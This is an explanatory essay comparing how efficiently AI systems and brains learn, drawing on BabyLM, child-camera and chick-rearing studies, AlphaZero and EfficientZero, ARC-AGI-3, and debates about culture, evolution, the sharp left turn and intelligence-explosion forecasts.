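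The 2026 round used a different mix of tests, so its overall scores cannot be compared with those from 2025. On 8 September 2026, the top model in the 10-million-word track had an overall score of 42.25, according to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Yang and colleagues' automated research system developed that model. The organisers' simplest baseline scored 37.38 (*Looped GPT-BERT*, 2026). The individual tests are more informative. In the table, the 10-million-word figures are the best among ten leading models that Yang and colleagues compared. For 100 million words, the BLiMP figure comes from *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), which took it from the leaderboard in May, and the EWoK figure comes from *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026).

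| Test | Words of training text | Best score (%) | Score from guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 100 million | 80.75 | 50 |
| Knowledge of the world (EWoK) | 100 million | 59.54 | 50 |
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 10 million | 73.11 | 50 |
| Entity tracking | 10 million | 29.40 | about 20 |
| Physical common sense (GlobalPIQA) | 10 million | 40.68 | 37.5 |

A model can thus learn much of what BLiMP tests from a human amount of text. Individual people scored about 89% on the test when it was created. The models' success bears on an old dispute in linguistics, because Noam Chomsky and his followers have argued that children could not work out grammar from what they hear unless they were born with some knowledge of it. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, conclude from the challenge that models can learn robust generalisations about language from human-scale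 data, though not by mechanisms that are plausible for people. A learner therefore doesn't need inborn grammar to get this far, but children may still have it.

The models are much weaker on knowledge of objects and places. Lack of inherited knowledge is one possible reason, but a child also learns about boxes by opening them, which a text model can't do. If this lack of direct experience were the main problem, training on images should help. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry trained on images and text beat the organisers' baselines, and that no entry trained through interaction with another model beat the best text-only ones. The evidence on images is weak, because the 2025 round had only one entry that used them, and the organisers supplied the images in a processed form that may have limited what a model could learn.

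The word limits also don't cover everything that goes into a model. The rules allow an outside model, trained on any amount of text, to write training material or give feedback, although entrants can't copy its weights or its probabilities for each word. People also supply knowledge, including what linguists have learned from centuries of studying word structure. One team used this knowledge to divide words into meaningful parts, such as stems and endings, instead of letting an algorithm choose fragments by frequency. Charpentier and colleagues report gains of about 20% on EWoK and 40% on entity tracking.

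### More computation on the same text

BabyLM models train on about as many words as a child hears, but with far less computation than a child's brain performs. The larger GPT-BERT model from 2025 has about 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens, including repeats. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or about 10¹⁸ operations in total. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second performs about 1.6 × 10²³ in five years, over 100,000 times as many. Most of a child's computation has nothing to do with language, but some of the child's apparent advantage could come from performing more computation on each sentence.

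*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how much extra computation can make up for missing text. The researchers fixed the amount of text and set no limit on computation. Training a bigger model for more passes over the text eventually fails because the model memorises it. With strong enough regularisation, however, the error kept falling as the model grew, along a smooth curve that let the researchers estimate where it would level off. When they combined the predictions of several independently trained models, the error levelled off at a lower value because the models' different mistakes partly cancelled out.

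With 200 million tokens, the full method could reach an error that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match. That factor is partly an extrapolation, because it is based on the error the curves approach as models and ensembles grow without limit. The finished model doesn't have to be enormous, since a single model one-eighth the size of the ensemble learned to imitate the ensemble and kept 83% of the benefit of combining models. In a model's further training on mathematical text, the researchers' methods cut the data needed by a factor of 17.5.

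Another way to get more out of a text is to hide a different random share of its words on each pass and train the model to restore them. Diffusion language models learn this way. Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues reported in 2025 that ordinary models, which predict the next word, learn almost as much from repeated text as from new text for only about four passes, while diffusion models can do so for about 100. A diffusion model was also the best new entry on language tasks in BabyLM's 100-million-word track that year.

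More computation doesn't always improve results. *Looped GPT-BERT* describes a model that runs the same layers repeatedly to do more computation with fewer parameters. The model, which has 12 million parameters, scored 71.19 on BLiMP, compared with 65.23 for a baseline with 124 million, but its overall score was lower (35.42 against 37.38). *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explores a similar design. In 2024, BabyLM entries that used more computation tended to do better. After the organisers limited repetition of the training data in 2025, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between computation and performance in either text-only track.

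A fivefold saving is modest next to the 30 to 600 times as much text that models need before in-context learning begins. It is still significant, because it came from fairly simple changes to the training method and required no knowledge of brains and no more human text. Nobody has shown how far such savings can go. These methods need fewer examples because they perform more operations, and a brain may do the same.

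### Learning from a child's view

Text is a poor substitute for a child's experience, so some researchers have trained networks on what a child sees and hears. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of video from a camera an Australian boy sometimes wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They paired frames with about 37,500 utterances spoken near him. The network learned to give similar internal representations to a frame and the words spoken at that moment, and different ones to frames and words that didn't go together.

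The team then gave the network a word and four pictures of the boy's surroundings, and it had to choose the picture that matched the word. It was right about 62% of the time on 22 words, compared with 25% for guessing. A network trained on randomly mismatched frames and utterances did little better than chance. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored about 67%. On 64 words with pictures of isolated objects that the boy had never seen, the child-trained network scored only about 35%.

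The network had no built-in assumptions about what words refer to, so a general learning rule is enough to learn some word meanings from a child's experience. Scientific American suggested that the right kind of data could dramatically narrow the gap between human and machine learning. But the experiment doesn't show whether the child or the network learns faster, because a two-year-old usually understands hundreds of words and can use many of them, while the network received only about 1% of the boy's waking experience. In 2025 Vong and Brenden Lake extended the approach to over 500 hours of video from three children, and networks trained on each child's recordings could again connect words with objects.

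Results are similar for vision without words. Orhan and Lake (2024) trained networks on 200 hours of unlabelled video from one child. On average, the best ones did about 70% as well as a strong network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It is unclear how much more video such networks would need to reach human level, and Orhan's own estimates have changed greatly. In 2021 he extrapolated that the methods of the time would need about a million years of video. Two years later he concluded that less than a human lifetime might be enough if the size of the network, the amount of video and the image resolution all increased together.

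Natural selection also helps shape what a child's video records. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) describes infants' attention to faces and voices as an inherited way of selecting data to learn from. A camera on a child's head points where the child turns, and adults often talk about whatever the child is looking at. A network trained on the recording benefits from these choices without having to make them. To learn without this help, it would need to control the camera itself.

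### Matching newly hatched chicks

Controlled rearing of chicks allows a closer comparison. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) used a video game engine to recreate the chambers in which chicks had been raised with a single object. They then trained vision transformers on images recorded by simulated agents moving through these chambers. Vision transformers have weaker built-in assumptions about images than most earlier vision networks, and many researchers thought they needed far more data than brains do. The only training signal was closeness in time. Images seen close together in time usually show the same thing, so the networks learned to represent them similarly.

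The transformers could recognise the object from new angles, as the chicks had. This suggests that a chick doesn't need to inherit knowledge of how objects look when they turn, because it could learn this from a few days of ordinary viewing. But the transformers did have a useful prior, the rule that nearby moments belong together. That rule works only if the world changes smoothly, which chicks' learning also seems to require. The team also had to train a simple classifier on labelled images to find out what the transformers had learned, while the chicks showed what they recognised by walking towards it.

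A harder task gave the opposite result. Manju Garimella and colleagues (2024) raised chicks with one object in front of one background, and all the chicks could recognise the object from new angles and against new backgrounds. The team also put several kinds of learning algorithm into simulated chicks that moved around a virtual copy of the chicks' chamber. None of the algorithms succeeded, because they had learned the object and its background as a single pattern. Chicks may inherit a tendency to separate objects from backgrounds, or learn to do so with a better rule, perhaps with help from activity in the egg. Together, the two experiments suggest that what a chick inherits matters more for separating objects from backgrounds than for recognising objects from new angles.

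### AlphaZero and what its designers built in

A machine can learn to play games without any human examples. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with random weights and the rules of a game, and learned by playing against itself. Its network estimated who would win from a given position and which moves were promising. A search then explored the consequences of those moves and usually found a better move than the network's first guess. The network learned to predict the search's choices and the final result of each game. This improved the next search, and the cycle repeated.

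AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours. It overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after about four hours. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155, lost six and drew the rest. It also learned shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in 12 hours and 24 million games. Someone who played ten games of chess a day for 20 years would play 73,000, so AlphaZero played about 600 times as many chess games.

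The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero had not started from nothing. Their designers had programmed in the rules and the tree search. They had also built into AlphaGo Zero the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board leaves the position equivalent, and they had structured the networks on the assumption that a local pattern can matter in the same way wherever it appears. Marcus concluded that these programs show the value of built-in structure.

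He was right that the programs had priors, but later results showed that some were unnecessary. AlphaZero didn't use the symmetries of the board, and still won 61% of its games of Go against AlphaGo Zero. Its successor MuZero (2020) kept the tree search but used learned predictions of what each move would lead to instead of the rules, and it matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go. So a small amount of structure that programmers could write down replaced everything people had learned about playing these games well. Outside games, engineers rarely have exact rules or a simulator that can run millions of trials cheaply and without error, so this success doesn't show that they could write down an equally short prior for the physical world.

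### Two hours of Atari

In 2015 DeepMind's DQN learned dozens of Atari video games from the screen and the score, but it needed 200 million frames of each, or about 38 days of continuous play. The professional tester who provided the human scores had practised each game for about two hours. Dupoux and colleagues call this kind of trial-and-error learning notoriously sample-inefficient. They point to predictive models as a remedy, because a learner that can predict the results of its actions can plan instead of trying everything.

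EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues presented in 2021, gets more from each experience by spending more computation on it. It is a version of MuZero that learns to predict how a game will unfold, with an extra training signal that compares its prediction of the next screen with the screen that appears. After 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play, its median score across 26 games was above the human tester's. DQN used 500 times as much play to get a comparable overall result. Two years later, Max Schwarzer and colleagues reached about human level with the same amount of play as EfficientZero and no tree search. Their program, BBF, also spent more computation on each experience, using a larger network and updating it eight times for every action.

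Engineers cut the amount of play needed about 500-fold in six years. This supports the claim that they can improve a learner quickly, though they developed these methods on the same games they used to test them. People still have an advantage early on because they already know about objects and games, and some of the programs' scores remain far below human scores. A median above 100% means only that the program beat the human tester in at least half of the games, often ones that reward fast reactions, and its scores differ widely between games.

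### Which kind of speed each experiment measures

The results bear on different measures of speed.

| Experiment | Measure of speed | Machine compared with a brain |
|---|---|---|
| BabyLM | Examples | Fairly close on grammar, far behind on other abilities |
| BabyLM | Operations | Less than one hundred-thousandth of a child's |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | Examples | No direct comparison, but about a fifth of the text that the ordinary method needs |
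| Vong and colleagues | Examples | Undecided, with about 1% of the child's experience and few words learned |
| Pandey and colleagues | Examples | About equal to chicks on new angles |
| Garimella and colleagues | Examples | Worse than chicks on new backgrounds |
| AlphaZero | Examples | Hundreds of times as many games |
| AlphaZero | Calendar time | Hours instead of years |
| EfficientZero | Examples | About equal to a person after two hours, but slower at first |

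AlphaZero's computation is harder to rank against a human player's. For chess, it generated games on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, each capable of at most 9.2 × 10¹³ simple operations per second. Over nine hours, that is at most 1.5 × 10²² operations. By a common estimate, a chess master needs 10,000 hours of practice. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would perform 3.6 × 10²² in that time. By this rough count, AlphaZero used about as many operations as a master does, but it played many more games and took much less time because thousands of chips worked in parallel.

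None of these experiments measured how many examples or operations a learner uses for each bit it retains. We can't calculate that figure from a test score, because two learners with the same score may have stored very different amounts of information. A network can memorise much of its training text without answering any more questions correctly, and a chick may remember many details of its chamber that no experimenter has tested.

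## What current AI systems take from human culture

Most of the AI systems in wide use in 2026 began by learning from text, images and computer code made by people. If such a system can explain calculus or tax law, that is usually because people worked these things out and wrote them down. So these systems don't acquire knowledge independently of evolution, because evolved brains and the cultures they built produced much of the knowledge in the training data.

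A student can learn calculus in a year, although mathematicians took almost two thousand years to get from Archimedes's methods to those of Newton and Leibniz. This doesn't mean that the student makes discoveries two thousand times faster than they did. Similarly, a learner that can read the answer to the 20-bit string puzzle off a page needs no guesses, and its reading speed doesn't indicate how many it would have needed without the page.

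Fast reading is still an advantage. At 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day, a person would need about 300,000 years to read the text on which Alibaba trained Qwen3. Machines can therefore absorb existing knowledge in far less calendar time than people can. Finding out whether they could also discover new knowledge quickly requires tests whose answers aren't already in the training data.

### Culture as a third learning process

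Culture preserves part of what brains learn and can pass it to unrelated people within days. In *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, an interview with the computer scientist Richard Sutton, Dwarkesh Patel gives an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. People who live by hunting seals in the Arctic have to know how to make the bait, find a seal and prepare the meat so that it doesn't poison them. No individual could reason all this out. Young hunters copy their elders and perhaps make small changes, and over many generations the method improves.

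Human culture changes through variation and selective retention, as Campbell described, but people choose many of the variations on purpose and can adopt a good one without waiting for a new generation. A bread recipe reflects inherited tastes, one cook's practice and thousands of years of other people's baking. A language model that learns the recipe benefits from all three, and nobody can tell from the text how much each contributed.

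### Pope's explanation of the human jump

Human abilities grew enormously in the last few tens of thousands of years, while human genes changed little. Some people expect something similar in AI, where a slow training process would produce an inner learner that suddenly improves much faster than training could improve it. They call this a sharp left turn. The AI researcher Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human jump had a cause that AI training doesn't share:

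1. In most species, each generation learns a great deal, and nearly all of it disappears when that generation dies. Only the changes in its genes remain.
2. Brains learn much faster than selection does. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while selection changes the population's genes once.
3. Culture allowed some of this learning to accumulate. Even if only one ten-thousandth of it lasted, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.
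4. The jump therefore came from removing a bottleneck. Brains had been improving smoothly, but until people could pass on what they learned, the improvement made little difference.
5. AI developers don't run a learner for billions of steps, delete it and then make one small change to its design. They put a large share of their computation into a single training run, so they have no comparable store of wasted learning to release.

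Pope concludes that human evolution offers no evidence about how suddenly AI will improve. He allows that AI could still improve quickly for other reasons, such as AI systems doing AI research.

The factor of 100,000 treats one update in a brain as equal to one generation of selection. Landauer's estimate that an adult's memory holds 10⁹ bits allows a rough check. If one ten-thousandth of that lasts, culture gains 100,000 bits per generation, which is 100,000 times the traditional figure of one bit for selection. But it is only 500 times the ceiling of 200 bits that follows from the limit of Hledík and colleagues. Pope also assumes the share that lasts, and he counts only one brain, although different people contribute different discoveries. Culture almost certainly accumulates information faster than selection does, but nobody knows how much faster.

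One commenter on the essay pointed to other ways information passes between generations without genes. Pope replied that these channels already carry about as much information as they can. A young chimpanzee that learns to crack nuts by watching its mother ends up knowing about as much as she did, so each generation gets the same fixed benefit. Human culture differs because the amount passed on can keep growing.

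A commenter asked whether it was just a big coincidence that the fastest learners evolution had produced were also its most powerful products, and suggested that brains are much better at searching per step of computation. Pope thinks that brains probably learn more per update than selection does, so the two explanations are compatible. But they have different implications for AI, because if a better learning algorithm caused most of the jump, finding one could produce a jump in AI too. The timing favours Pope's explanation. Patel notes that people seem to have had modern brains 60,000 years ago but began farming only about 10,000 years ago, which makes sense if culture needed a long time to build up.

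The comparison with AI in the last step is weaker than the rest. Pope doubted that OpenAI's tuning experiments for GPT-4 combined used as much computation as the final training run. But Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used most of its 2024 research computation on work other than the final training runs of released models. The analogy still fails, because researchers keep the results of their experiments and the imbalance is far smaller than a billion to one.

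A more serious problem is that what a trained model works out while helping someone usually disappears when the session ends, much as an animal's learning disappears when it dies. In *AGI is still a decade away*, Patel put Pope's argument to Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, saying that AI gets cultural accumulation automatically because new models can learn from the same text as old ones and from each other. Karpathy answered "yes and no". Models had no culture of their own, he said in October 2025, because they didn't write books for other models or keep a growing body of notes for their own use. Pope's bottleneck may therefore exist in AI when models are used, rather than when they are trained. Some products now save notes that the model can reread later, which begins to remove that bottleneck.

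### Whether pretraining can stand in for evolution

A child gets knowledge from culture but also starts with a brain that natural selection has shaped. In late 2025, several prominent researchers disagreed about whether pretraining gives a machine an equivalent starting point.

Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, thinks language models don't get prior knowledge from human text. He told Patel that they learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. "You can't have prior knowledge if you don't have ground truth", he argued, because a prior is a first guess about the truth, and a learner needs some way to check its guesses. He wants machines to learn as animals do, by acting and seeing the consequences. Sutton accepts Henrich's account of seal hunting but considers culture a small addition to trial-and-error learning. He said that understanding a squirrel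 would take researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

Sutton's definition of a prior is narrower than it needs to be. Natural selection favored a gazelle's inherited expectations if gazelles that had them left more young, whether or not the expectations were true. A starting point can serve as a prior if it makes later learning faster, and there is direct evidence that pretraining does. Gan and Isola found that random changes often improve a pretrained network but almost never help an untrained one. Patel gave Sutton another example, in which companies train language models further on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. The resulting models have reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a matter of computation, while facts about the physical world have to be learned from experience.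 That is a reasonable doubt about how far the method extends, but in raising it he concedes that a prior from text can be useful where something tests the results.

Karpathy takes a middle position. Like Zador, he thinks that evolution built a great deal into animals' brains, but he says that engineers don't know how to repeat this. Instead, they can train models to imitate documents from the internet, which he calls "crappy evolution". Because the process is different, he expects it to produce a different kind of mind. He told Patel that "we're building ghosts or spirits", not animals.

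Patel objected that evolution supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that pretraining does both, because a network picks up facts and also develops circuits that let it learn from examples within a session. He suspects that models rely too much on the facts and so do badly when a problem is unlike anything on the internet. He would like to remove most of the facts and keep what he calls the "cognitive core". The remaining network would be more like what a genome provides.

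Patel also tried to compare how much information a model keeps in these two kinds of learning. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.07 bits of storage in its weights per token. During a session, each token the model reads adds 320 kilobytes to its working memory, about 35 million times as much. But this ratio compares storage rather than information. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so learning which one came next provides at most 17 bits, however much memory the model uses to represent it. A fairer ratio is in the hundreds. A model still retains far more detail per token from what it has just read than from its training, but only until the session ends.

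Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, doubts that stored knowledge explains the human advantage. In his interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He grants that evolution may have given people strong priors for seeing and moving. But people also reliably learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people probably have a better learning algorithm.

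This is a good argument against inherited knowledge of mathematics, but hardly anyone believes in that. It is weaker against general priors about objects, quantities and causes, which could help with new subjects as well as old ones. People also invented mathematics and programming for minds like their own, so both may suit human priors better than an arbitrary subject would. And a better learning algorithm would itself be a product of natural selection.

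In Adam Marblestone's view, evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions. Pretraining usually has only one, which measures how badly the model predicted the next token. A model can learn from text what people fear, want and pay attention to, but it doesn't receive the signals that direct a baby's learning towards these things. If those signals are evolution's main contribution, adding more text may be an inefficient way to replace them.

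### Priors learned from human-made data

In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a machine can acquire human-like priors from material that people produced. They had the language model Claude 2 invent thousands of small learning problems, such as predicting a person's weight from the calories they eat, with 20 pairs of numbers as data. They then used meta-learning to train a new network on these problems, so that it would learn each new one from a few examples without changing its weights.

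About 75% of the roughly 10,000 invented problems of this type had a straight-line relationship, usually with both quantities rising together. People find such relationships easiest to learn and tend to expect them. The trained network had the same biases. In one test, people saw a scatter of points and drew the curve they thought lay behind it. The network predicted their drawings better than a similar network trained on problems from a prior that researchers had written by hand. Beyond the range of the points, where the prior matters most, its average squared error was 0.022, against 0.042 for the other network.

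The team tested the method on 15 experiments in all, which also included sorting objects into categories and choosing between two options. The network generally predicted people's choices better than established psychological models, though not always by much. In one sorting experiment, it best explained the choices of an estimated 43% of participants, while an older model best explained those of 41%. Using language models directly to predict people's choices worked less well.

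A network can acquire some human expectations from a modest number of problems without anyone writing the expectations down. The problems came from a model trained on human writing. Jagadish and colleagues, following Alison Gopnik and others, describe such models as a cultural technology that condenses what societies know. The study can't show whether people inherit these expectations or learn them from similar experience. It also measures how closely the network resembles people, and expectations that reproduce human mistakes are not necessarily the best ones for a machine.

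*Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (Kumar, 2026) compares instruction tuning, a later stage of training, with evolution. After pretraining, a model can continue a text but often doesn't do what a user asks. Developers then train it on many examples of instructions with suitable responses, after which it can follow instructions for tasks it wasn't trained on. Kumar proposes that natural selection gave people a similar bias toward following instructions. An adult who hears the rules of a new task can often perform it correctly on the first attempt, whereas macaques need many rewarded trials to learn even a simple link between a signal and a response.

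Kumar's evidence comes mainly from earlier work on animals and children. In an experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, children copied everything an adult did to complete a task, including pointless steps, while chimpanzees skipped those steps. A young seal hunter needs to copy as the children did, without understanding the reason for each step. Puppies follow human pointing better than wolf pups of a similar age, which suggests that selection can produce a bias of this kind. Kumar predicts that disrupting the prefrontal cortex while people hear instructions would impair new tasks more than practised ones, but he reports no new experiment. Adults have also spent years following instructions at home and at school, so their skill could come more from practice than from inheritance.

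If Kumar is right, the comparison is encouraging for engineers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model from 2022, was tuned first on about 13,000 example prompts and then on ratings of its answers. That is very little data compared with the number of lives natural selection would have needed. But people supplied both the examples and the ratings, and the model had already been trained on an enormous amount of text in which people tell each other what to do.

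### Learning an unfamiliar game

Recalling human knowledge helps a system less in situations that nobody has written about. The ARC Prize Foundation designed *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) to create such situations. Each environment is a small turn-based game without instructions. The player has to work out what the actions do and what the goal is, then apply what it has learned to harder levels. The designers avoided language and cultural knowledge and relied only on basic notions of the kind that Spelke calls core knowledge, such as objects and geometry. People can solve every environment.

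The scoring measures sample efficiency, with actions as the unit of experience. For each level that a system completes, the foundation divides the number of actions in a human reference run by the number the system used, then squares the result. A system that needs 20 actions where the human run took 10 scores 25% on that level. An unfinished level scores zero.

When the test appeared in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%, by the foundation's revised figures. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. On 3 September, the foundation reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A system that finished every level would score 0.50% if it used about 14 times as many actions as the human reference on each level, and 62.7% if it used about 1.26 times as many. Actual scores reflect both slow and unfinished levels, so these ratios are only a guide.

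Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows the game to a model and passes back its moves. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The foundation treats the standard result as the fair one for comparing companies. Much of Astra's shortfall on the standard harness seems to have come from lacking a good way to keep track of a long game, which engineers were able to supply.

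These results undercut the claim that systems trained on human data can only repeat what people have already written. They also contrast with the performance of an agent that Dubey and colleagues trained from scratch, which needed over a thousand times as many actions as people did on a simple game. The games and methods differ too much for a precise comparison, but the contrast is what one would expect if pretraining supplies priors that help in some of the same ways as human ones.

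The test doesn't exclude human help, however. People designed the games around ideas they find natural, and a model can learn those ideas from human text and images. Companies could also train later models on similar games once the format was public, so part of the rise since March may reflect practice. The score counts only actions, so a system may do far more computation than a person between moves without losing points.

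### Learning that stops after training

Dupoux and colleagues argue that current AI systems can't keep learning for life as animals do. They write that a deployed model learns "essentially nothing" from its own experience. If its surroundings change, experts have to collect new data, choose a training method and build a new version. On this view, people still do much of what looks like machine learning, and any comparison of learning speed between machines and brains should count their work.

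"Essentially nothing" is too strong if it includes learning within a session, which a good score on *ARC-AGI-3* requires, but it is closer to the truth about lasting changes to the weights. Dupoux and colleagues mention recent methods that adjust a model during use, but consider them minor variations on a rigid system compared with a child, who learns a whole language that way. Saved notes don't fully solve the problem either. Someone who practises the violin gains skills that a written record of the lessons wouldn't provide.

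Sutton has acted on this criticism by founding a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they consider synthetic data, which AI systems generate for training, "a big mistake". Karpathy, by contrast, hopes that models will one day write books for other models. If they did, and if something checked the books against the world, machines could accumulate knowledge much as cultures do.

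Dupoux and colleagues propose a system with three parts. One learns by observing, another learns by acting, and a controller decides when to use each and what to learn from. The controller would stay fixed during the system's life, like an inherited instinct to look at faces. They suggest finding a good controller, and good starting weights for the other parts, through an outer loop modelled on evolution, in which each simulated lifetime produces a single score. They think fully autonomous learners of broad scope are probably decades away, though they give no calculation for this.

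Such a search would need millions of simulated lives. If each of a million learners received 60 million words, about as many as a child in a talkative home hears by age five, the total would be 6 × 10¹³ words. That is only about twice the text used for Qwen3, so this much experience could be supplied. Much of the difficulty is in building simulated worlds that are realistic enough to teach something useful, respond to what the learner does and run much faster than real time. Human text alone can't provide such a world because it doesn't respond to the learner's actions.

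## Forecasts of fast machine learning drawn from the argument

Cotra's anchors were meant to forecast when a powerful AI system would arrive. Other writers have used evolution to forecast how quickly such a system would learn and improve once it existed. These forecasts are expert judgements, and can be judged only by the inferences behind them and, where enough time has passed, by whether they came true.

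### Yudkowsky on unused information

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people extract only a tiny part of what their observations could reveal. His story *That Alien Message* (2008) is set in a world where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to flicker, one per second, and after a month and a half the flickers have carried 4,194,304 bits. The next message comes ten years later. Scientists have a decade to study each message, and from the first three they work out most of the physics of another universe, where the senders live. The senders think far more slowly than people do. By their clocks, humanity takes only three days from its first lesson in their language to build its own tiny machines in their world.

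Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. Two frames show how fast the apple is moving, and a third shows whether its speed is changing.

The frames could not show that general relativity is correct. At the Earth's surface, its predictions for a falling apple differ from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion, or about a nanometre in a fall of one metre, which is far too little for a webcam to detect. Yudkowsky claims only that the machine would consider the theory, perhaps while still preferring Newton's.

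He also accepts that there is a limit to how much can be learned from each bit of data, and that data unrelated to a question can't help answer it. He compares human performance with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express, favours shorter programs and discards those that conflict with the data. It would need very few examples but infinite computation, so no machine can carry it out, and it is unknown how close a real machine could come.

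The scientists in the story also start with evolved brains and centuries of mathematics. In the LessWrong discussion *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, a commenter objected that such feats can be faked by giving a machine 89 of the 90 bits of the right hypothesis, roughly the ones people are born with, and then acting surprised when it finds the last. The story makes it easier to believe that a machine could learn much faster than people, but it gives no reason to think that the machine could do so without human priors.

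### Returns on better design

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares this process to a nuclear reactor. Each neutron leads on average to k new ones, so the reaction dies out if k is below one and grows if k is above one. In the first reactor k was only 1.0006, yet the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. For AI, k is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible, and Yudkowsky expects it to be well above one.

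One of Yudkowsky's reasons is that humanity uses its brains inefficiently. Seven billion brains perform around 10²⁶ operations per second by his count, but few people are scientists, each scientist spends years learning what others already know, and they share ideas only through slow channels such as speech. The chess program Deep Rybka played better than the former world champion Garry Kasparov on 2.8 billion operations per second, several hundred thousand times fewer than a common estimate for one brain. He suspects that a well-funded project could buy enough computing power to match humanity's effective effort on a problem such as improving AI.

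Chess is weak evidence for this, because programmers knew how to reduce it to a fast search, and nobody knows whether research can be reduced in a similar way. Yudkowsky also cites a 1999 game in which Kasparov beat a team of thousands who voted on each move. He later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the example.

Another reason comes from human evolution. If brains became much harder to improve as they got better, the later stages should have taken much longer than the earlier ones. Yet fossils suggest that the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took less time than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and human brains look much like enlarged chimpanzee brains. Selection for intelligence may have grown stronger, which would hide any rising difficulty. Yudkowsky replies that each useful mutation must still have given a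 fair advantage. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population of N individuals, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread, so evolution would have nearly stopped if the advantages had become tiny.

But this argument is about reproductive advantage, and an AI designer cares about problem-solving. Once people could learn from one another, a slightly better memory may have become a much bigger advantage because there was more to remember. Mutations could then keep bringing a large reproductive advantage even as each one added less ability than the last. Yudkowsky concedes a similar point about sexual selection, which can disproportionately reward a small difference in cleverness. If Pope is right that culture caused most of the jump in human ability, we can learn little from the fossil record about how much a better brain design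 improves problem-solving.

Yudkowsky also argues that each stage should be easier for engineers than it was for evolution. By his formula, a gene that raises fitness by 3% needs about 875 generations to spread through 500,000 individuals, and has only a 6% chance of doing so. Evolution has produced freely rotating wheels only a few times, because half a wheel is useless, whereas an engineer can imagine the whole wheel before building it. If engineers took 80 years to build the equivalent of *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished to see them take another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*.

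The comparison assumes that engineers face difficulties in roughly the same order as evolution did. They haven't, since language models could write essays before any robot could handle objects as well as an ape. Engineers may find every stage easier than evolution did and still get stuck on one that evolution passed quickly.

### Hanson on accumulated content

The economist Robin Hanson debated these questions with Yudkowsky in late 2008. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson thought machine intelligence could make the world economy double every month to every year. He doubted, however, that one AI project could find a few design insights and get far ahead of everyone else within weeks.

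Hanson thought that the ability to do things depends mostly on accumulated knowledge and skills, which take a long time to build. He cited the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, whose program Eurisko had searched for useful rules of thumb, including rules for finding better rules. Lenat came to believe that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little, so he started Cyc, a huge database of facts that people entered by hand. Hanson considered Cyc a promising approach.

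Hanson has kept to this general view. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2016), he said that the brain appears to contain many modules, so improving any one helps the whole only a little. If a task spends equal time in each of 100 modules, for instance, doubling the speed of one makes the task only 0.5% faster. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that he believes intelligence consists mainly of many tools that are not fully general. He also thinks human language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain.

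The debate is old enough for some of its predictions to be checked. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the record, scores several of them:

| Subject | What Yudkowsky expected | What Hanson expected | Better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | It would fail | It was promising | Yudkowsky |
| Copies of scanned human brains | AI would come first | The copies were slightly more likely to come first | Yudkowsky |
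| Sharing learned content between AI systems | Difficult | Easier as designs became standard | Hanson |
| Sharing improvements between AI projects | Difficult | Easier as designs became standard | Hanson |
| Computing power | Much less important than algorithms | Very important | Hanson |

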